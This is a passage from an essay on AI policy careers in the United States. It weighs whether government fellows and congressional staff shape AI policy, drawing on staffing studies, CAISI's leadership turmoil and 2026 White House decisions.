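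None of this has protected effective altruism more broadly from attack. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) quotes the Department of War's slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, who called the movement's ideology "dangerous". It describes the attacks as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit wider public anxiety about AI. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports a parallel effort to make Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the face of "doomerism".

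Sacks wants product liability, rather than government approval of models, to discipline AI companies, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability creates no approval process that incumbents could use to keep out competitors. But courts act mostly after the damage is done, which is little use if the damage is catastrophic or exceeds what a company can pay. Sacks also told CBS News that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

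His critics accuse him of capture in turn. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who has steered policy to benefit the industry. Stretton's rule would apply at least as strongly to an official with AI investments as to a fellow who receives a stipend.

### Service or agenda

The replies about funding create a problem for the rest of the case. If fellows only carry out the wishes of the officials they work for, neither the donors' views nor the choice of fellow matters much, and placing people changes policy less than "personnel is policy" suggests. Placements could matter a great deal if fellows pursue their own aims, but then voters have reason to ask who chose the fellows and who pays them.

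In public, Horizon takes the first position. It told the Examiner that fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization", and a spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said that the senator decides policy and that senior staff always supervise the fellow. Zwetsloot is closer to the second position when he advises passive recruits to settle on something they want to change.

A middle answer is that fellows make an office more competent without choosing its goals. In Schneider's interview, Zwetsloot quoted a colleague who had been a fellow in Congress and saw the job as mobilising expertise, not being the expert. Zwetsloot also told Bordelon that offices need their own specialists so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. The 2022 chip rule illustrates how much such loyal service can matter. A drafter who spotted the loophole that Nvidia later used, and persuaded the bureau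 to close it, would have changed the outcome a lot while serving the government's own goal.

The answer works less well when the principal has no clear goal. Kumar Garg told Schneider about White House events that brought in sixty mayors. The office in charge only wanted the mayors to have a good day, so Garg got the guest list and arranged to pitch them policy ideas. He overruled nobody, but no elected official had picked those ideas. Similarly, a senator might ask a fellow to suggest witnesses for a hearing on "the risks of AI". A fellow who lists three biosecurity experts, or three experts on hiring discrimination, has partly decided what the hearing is about.

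Staff therefore have the most influence in situations where they are least accountable. This is true of every congressional aide, including those on the public payroll, but with a fellowship, an outside organisation with donors selects the candidates. An office can limit the problem by knowing who the donors are, asking for options the fellow disagrees with and getting a second opinion, though busy offices don't have time for all of that.

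### Risks and costs for the insider

80,000 Hours recommends government work but warns that it carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other AI governance careers. An official can tie AI safety to one political camp, which makes it easier for the other camp to dismiss. An official can also give the false impression that someone is managing the risks, or help suppress technology that would have done a lot of good. Mistakes in government also last longer, because a bad policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report.

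The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, illustrates the worry about false reassurance. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House. People who know only that the government tests AI models may feel safer than they should. The staff may be doing excellent work, but outsiders have little way to check.

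80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid actions that might have a large downside and to get training before attempting anything ambitious. A defender of the insider strategy can add that leaving these posts empty, or filling them with people who don't understand AI, is also risky. This is a fair reply to the objection that an insider might draft a bad rule. It is a weaker reply to the objection about false reassurance, because a respected expert makes a weak institution look stronger.

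Party ties also limit who can get in. In October 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman reposted *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, an essay by an unnamed acquaintance who had asked experts and people with first-hand experience. The author had heard that a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton cost someone a fairly important appointee post years later. For career jobs under Trump, the author guessed that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats makes getting hired about 20 percent harder, and noted that screening civil servants this way is illegal. Technical jobs without a leadership role seemed mostly unaffected. Public ties to effective altruism or AI safety might be a bigger barrier than party, and the author thought this was also true under Biden. These are rough estimates from private conversations, but they suggest that the people most committed to the cause may have the hardest time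 getting in.

The same pressures encourage silence. The essay's scoring quiz for readers considering government work subtracts points for public statements that sound anti-Trump, and more if they are easy to find. Someone who hopes to join an agency in five years has a reason to stop criticising the administration now. Once inside, a career official in a post that Trump stripped of job protection can be fired for resisting a presidential directive.

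### Campaigning from outside

Some groups think this is a bad bargain and campaign publicly. ControlAI briefs legislators and urges members of the public to contact them, while PauseAI organises protests and wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Their case is strongest when the obstacle is a leader's settled view. In September 2026 Trump quickly rejected the idea of an international slowdown, despite warnings from Altman and Amodei, so a fellow in government could not have drafted one for him to sign. Voters might change his mind or his successor's, and much of the public is already worried. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

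Campaigners also avoid much of the accountability problem, because they state their demands openly and officials are free to refuse. They can criticise an agency as soon as it makes a mistake. Protesters are unlikely to be mistaken for a senator's neutral advisers, but donors pay for campaigns too, so Skaggs's demand for disclosure still applies.

The reply is that a campaign can win and still get a useless law. If Congress voted for a pause, somebody would have to define which training runs it covers, decide who inspects the data centres, and work out what happens when a company splits one large run into several small ones. The chip rule dealt with a simpler problem and still needed a major revision within a year. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, but a statement of support leaves nearly all of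 that drafting undone.

This shows that a successful campaign needs insiders, but not that the next concerned person should become one. If political will is missing, another skilled drafter will spend years with nothing to draft, but if a law is likely soon, the drafter needs to be in government already. People who disagree about the insider strategy often disagree about which of these situations the United States is in.

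The two routes also interfere with each other. The essay's author worries that if everyone who understands AI safety avoids political donations to protect a future job, the politicians who champion the issue will face well-funded opponents alone. The author therefore suggests that the few people exceptionally suited to government refrain from donating, while most others feel free to donate. Stein-Perlman goes further and thinks that for almost everyone, the good a large donation does strongly outweighs the personal downsides. The essay's author expects that the government may at some point need between one and five very senior AI specialists from outside, and finds it hard to imagine a crucial need for more than 40 people while hiring stays this selective. If these estimates are roughly right, most technical people give up little by publicly taking a side.

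People outside government can also help without joining a campaign. *How to shape policy from outside government*, a guide in Horizon's newsletter, is subtitled "The highest-leverage position is being a translator." A researcher who can explain a technical problem in terms an agency can use may influence a rule without working there, though someone inside still has to ask for the advice or at least read it.

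## Evidence on whether staff change policy

Supporters and critics of the insider strategy both assume that staff affect policy. Congress is the easiest place to test this, because the House publishes its payroll and anyone can count the bills each office introduces.

### What happens when congressional staff change offices

An office that introduces many bills may have good staff or an energetic member. *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025) separates the two explanations by following aides who change offices. If the old office then writes fewer bills and the new one writes more, the aide probably accounts for part of the difference. The study's data, from House payrolls for 2016 to 2022, include about 15,000 staffers, of whom roughly 2,800 switched offices.

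Kao and Ji estimate that staff account for at least 40 percent of the gap in bills written between high-output and low-output offices. If high-output offices averaged 20 bills and low-output offices averaged 10, staff would explain at least four of the ten extra bills. The effect appears in the quarter when a staffer arrives, and Kao and Ji find no sign that it began earlier, which makes it less likely that productive people join offices that are already improving.

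The staff share drops to between 20 and 25 percent for bills that get out of committee or pass a House vote, stages where committee staff and party leaders have more say. It returns to about 40 percent for bills that become law.

This is good evidence that staff matter as a group, but weaker evidence about the effect of adding one fellow. A House member can employ up to 18 full-time staff, so the 40 percent describes a whole team. Kao and Ji also find that the staffers within an office are highly substitutable, which supports Schneider's worry that the next candidate would have done nearly as well. The people they tracked already knew how Congress works, while a technologist from a lab may need months to learn. Counting bills also doesn't show whether a bill's definition of "advanced AI" is sound or useless.

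Kao and Ji's results on ideology are more encouraging for the case for AI governance careers. On the main left-right divide, members account for most of the differences between offices' bills, and staff mainly pull extreme offices towards the middle of their party. On less partisan issues, staff account for about 80 percent of the differences. If AI continues to split both parties, staff may have unusual room to influence a member's position on it, though Kao and Ji did not test AI bills.

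An earlier study looked for the mark that senior aides leave on the members they serve. Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, linked two members whenever the same aide had worked for both in the current Congress or the previous two. They then estimated, for each Congress from 1997 to 2010:

*member's score = usual predictors + ρ × average score of linked members + error*

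A positive ρ means that members who shared an aide are more alike than the usual predictors would suggest. Those predictors include seniority and committee membership for legislative effectiveness, and party and district preferences for voting. Montgomery and Nyhan found this similarity in effectiveness among members who had shared senior staff, such as a chief of staff. They found it in voting records only when they also counted policy staff.

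Similar members might just hire similar people. To check, Montgomery and Nyhan also examined links through junior aides, who have little influence on legislation, and links through senior aides who had not yet moved. They could not use future moves to check the voting result, because members' voting records barely change from one Congress to the next, so the evidence for that result is weaker. It also may not hold elsewhere. In the Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico houses, members who shared personal staff did not consistently vote more alike. A positive ρ does not show improvement either, since a bad chief of staff could make two members equally ineffective.

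*How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz, Volden and colleagues, 2018) finds that having experienced staff is associated with producing more legislation, and more significant legislation, mainly among committee chairs and new members. Strong members may attract experienced staff, so a sudden loss of staff is better evidence. In 1995 the House abolished legislative service organizations, which had given some caucus leaders extra staff, and LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* reports that those leaders became less effective. Republicans also took over the House that year, so some of the decline may come from the loss of a majority rather than the loss of staff.

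These studies favour a job in a committee chair's office over one in a typical member's. They also suggest that experience in Congress matters, which a new AI fellow lacks.

### Loyalty, competence and federal performance

In the executive branch, researchers can compare officials who got their jobs in different ways. Lewis reports "virtual consensus" that large numbers of appointees let presidents move agency policy towards their own preferences, as Reagan's supporters claimed. Studies find such shifts in civil rights, environmental policy, workplace safety and antitrust enforcement.

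However, the programmes that appointees run tend to be worse managed. Researchers found that the government's own management scores were lower for federal programmes run by appointees than for similar ones run by career managers. The gap was largest for appointees from the president's campaign, and it persisted when the researchers used only scores that senior executives considered valid. *Presidential Appointments and Personnel* (Lewis 2011) describes presidents as trading off influence over policy against agency performance.

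Management scores are a rough measure, and presidents don't assign appointees to programmes at random, but surveys of federal employees show the same pattern. Lewis attributes career managers' advantage partly to background, since they usually know the subject and the agency better. He also blames turnover, because appointees expect to stay two or three years at most and have little reason to plan beyond that. A fellow who stays twelve months may have more technical knowledge than the appointee but has even less reason to plan ahead.

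*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched federal personnel records with voter registrations to study procurement officers, the career staff who oversee government contracts. It compared the same officer's contracts under presidents of different parties and found greater cost overruns and delays when the officer's politics differed from the president's. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu think the most likely reason is that these officers are less motivated.

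The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Lewis compares different managers and finds that those with more relevant experience do better, which supports the competence reading of "personnel is policy". The procurement study follows the same officer from one president to the next. The officer's skills barely change, but their political alignment with the president does, so the result supports the loyalty reading. It doesn't support replacing the officer with a loyalist who has never managed a contract, because the loss of skill could easily outweigh the gain in motivation.

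Neither study measures the quality of a policy, and overseeing a contract is very different from drafting a rule on AI. Still, the procurement result suggests that technologists who join an administration they dislike may do worse work even if they don't try to obstruct anyone.

### What survives turnover

A government body can outlast the administration that created it. The Biden administration created CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration kept it, giving it its current initials in 2025. In 2026 the administration replaced "AI" in the full name with "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term.

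Leadership has been the least stable part of CAISI. In April 2026 it hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July without a public explanation (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of CAISI's parent institute then became acting director while keeping the other job. CAISI's budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's.

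Model testing continued. CAISI has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). But CAISI stopped publishing its results, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The White House finalised the voluntary framework that month without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

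In October the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials into its own offices, where they would report to science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could give the testers more influence and perhaps more money, but critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes.

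The technical function survived a change of party and the loss of two directors, a better outcome than a pessimist would have predicted in January 2025. But the public can no longer see the results. Someone who joined in 2024 to build better tests may have achieved something lasting, but much less remains of the work to keep the public informed.

The wider civil service lost far more people in 2025, more than 300,000 from a workforce of about 2.4 million. Kupor told *Statecraft* that only about 25,000 of these departures were layoffs or dismissals of recent hires. The rest were ordinary attrition, early retirements and a programme that paid people to resign. Kupor thinks many of these people decided the job was no longer what they had signed up for.

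It's unclear from these totals how many AI specialists left. But voluntary departures can be especially damaging to technical capacity, because people with good outside offers can leave most easily. Lewis also reports that federal executives who see their agencies as politicised invest less in expertise and are more likely to plan to leave. The tax service had to bring back thousands of people, and the National Weather Service about 100 meteorologists. A few dozen fellows a year can fill particular gaps but can't make up for losses on that scale.

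### How Dean Ball wrote the AI Action Plan

Dean Ball's account of the 2025 AI Action Plan is the most detailed description of a staff member working on AI policy. Ball was a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which has no budget authority over agencies and can't order them to do anything. He told *Statecraft* that he still had considerable power over the plan because he "held the pen" for most of the drafting. When two agencies wanted incompatible changes, he decided what the text would say.

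Ball also designed the review process, sending each agency only the sections that concerned it so that agencies could not all comment on the whole plan. He describes the result as 20 to 40 small parallel negotiations. The plan was about three-quarters finished by late April, and he spent the next two and a half months persuading agencies to accept it. The final version had more than 90 recommendations.

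Most of the research behind them predated Ball's job. He concluded that the White House was a poor place to develop new ideas and that people needed to "come in with ideas fully baked". A section on agriculture never appeared because he had too few proposals he felt sure of. This is decent evidence that the choice of author affected the contents, since a different author would have arrived with different ideas. It also suggests that much of the thinking that influences policy happens outside government.

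Trump set the limits by rescinding Biden's executive order on AI and ordering a new plan before Ball began drafting. The personnel office asked candidates to predict what position the president would take on issues he had never discussed, and to defend the prediction. Ball had wide discretion over details, partly because the White House had already selected someone likely to use it as the president would want. This selection method resembles Moffit's, although Ball also had expertise.

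Implementation depended less on technical knowledge. The plan recommended actions without requiring them, and Ball said they would happen if enough people in the White House kept caring. He said that knowing how AI models work would not help him much in getting intelligence agencies to track Chinese AI laboratories, for example, and that people who already had the agencies' trust would do better. This was one of his reasons for leaving.

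Ball had also heard that White House staff heavily influenced the Biden administration's export controls on chips. If so, staff helped shape the rule that let the A800 through, including its flaws. Both of his examples come from an insider who has an interest in insiders being seen as important, and his account of the chip controls is second-hand.

### The White House in 2026

By 2026 senior officials had stopped leaving AI to their staff. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported in September that they had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails. That should have reduced the discretion of people like Ball.

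On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode and reports that OpenAI had initially limited the release of a new model at the government's request. New AI capabilities are the best explanation for why an administration that favoured light regulation restricted two companies within months. The president's allies had been attacking Anthropic, which may help explain why it got an order while OpenAI got a request. There is little sign that new staff caused the change. The idea of using export controls in this way may well have come from staff, but it isn't clear whose it was.

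In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead AI policy. Clayton had been a federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The appointment followed public alarm from technology executives, much of which Trump had brushed aside, and came days after he announced that AI companies had signed a voluntary safety accord. The job arose from events and politics, and Trump gave it to a senior official he already knew instead of an AI specialist.

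Kupor and the Pentagon's Emil Michael are among the other members of Clayton's task force, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). If that period began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. Until then it is too soon to say whether Clayton has changed policy.

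New staff explain the events of December much better. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had spent eight months coordinating the departments working on AI. After her departure and other staff upheavals, the White House was trying to fill a "void", according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. Clayton's task force had been set up to report to Trump and Wiles, and she left about two months after it began.

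This is the clearest case in 2026 of one person's departure affecting AI policy. But Wiles could coordinate cabinet departments because she was chief of staff and had Trump's confidence. The case supports "personnel is policy" at the top of government, and provides little evidence about whether a technically trained aide several levels below could change policy.

### The midterms and outside pressure

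Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Groups campaigning for AI safety did well in the election, and the industry's groups did poorly.

According to the same analysis, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats probably won their new majority for other reasons, so campaigners can't take much credit for it. Campaign groups can also improve their record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. The result is better evidence that supporting AI regulation is politically safe than that campaigning for it wins elections.

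Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes, so a bill in 2027 would be a better test than the election. The new majority will also take control of committees in January and hire staff for them. If a serious AI bill follows, it will be hard to tell how much of it was due to public pressure and how much to the new staff.

### A study that would settle more of this

No study appears to compare offices that received AI fellows with similar offices that did not. Horizon's placement figures cover fellows' careers, and the federal hiring pilots measured how candidates were selected, so neither shows whether staff changed policy. Comparing host offices with all other offices would mislead, because an office that wants an AI fellow already cares about AI.

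Horizon's matching process offers a better comparison. Most fellows get several offers and accept one, so the offices a fellow turned down can serve as a control group for the office that hired the fellow. Researchers could follow both groups from two years before the placement to two years after it. The comparison would be unsound if the host offices were already improving faster than the others before the fellow arrived. The result would also be suspect if the host offices' work on farming or veterans improved as much as their work on AI.

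Counting AI bills would be easier than judging their quality. Technical experts who did not know which offices had fellows could grade the bills and amendments for workable definitions, obvious loopholes and clear responsibility for enforcement. Researchers could then check which provisions became law, whether Congress or an agency soon had to correct them, and whether any improvement in the office's work lasted after the fellow left. They could also test the critics' main fear by checking whether host offices moved towards the views of Horizon's donors.

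The sample would be small, since the Washington Examiner counted fifteen Horizon fellows in congressional offices in 2025. By a standard calculation, comparing fifteen host offices with fifteen others would reliably detect only an effect of about one standard deviation or larger, roughly enough to lift a middling office above five-sixths of its peers. Few people would expect one fellow to do that. Pooling several years of placements and including fellows from other programmes would make smaller effects detectable. Agencies would be harder to study than Congress because they rarely publish their early drafts, and a fellow's most useful contribution may be to remove a bad sentence before anyone outside the office sees it.
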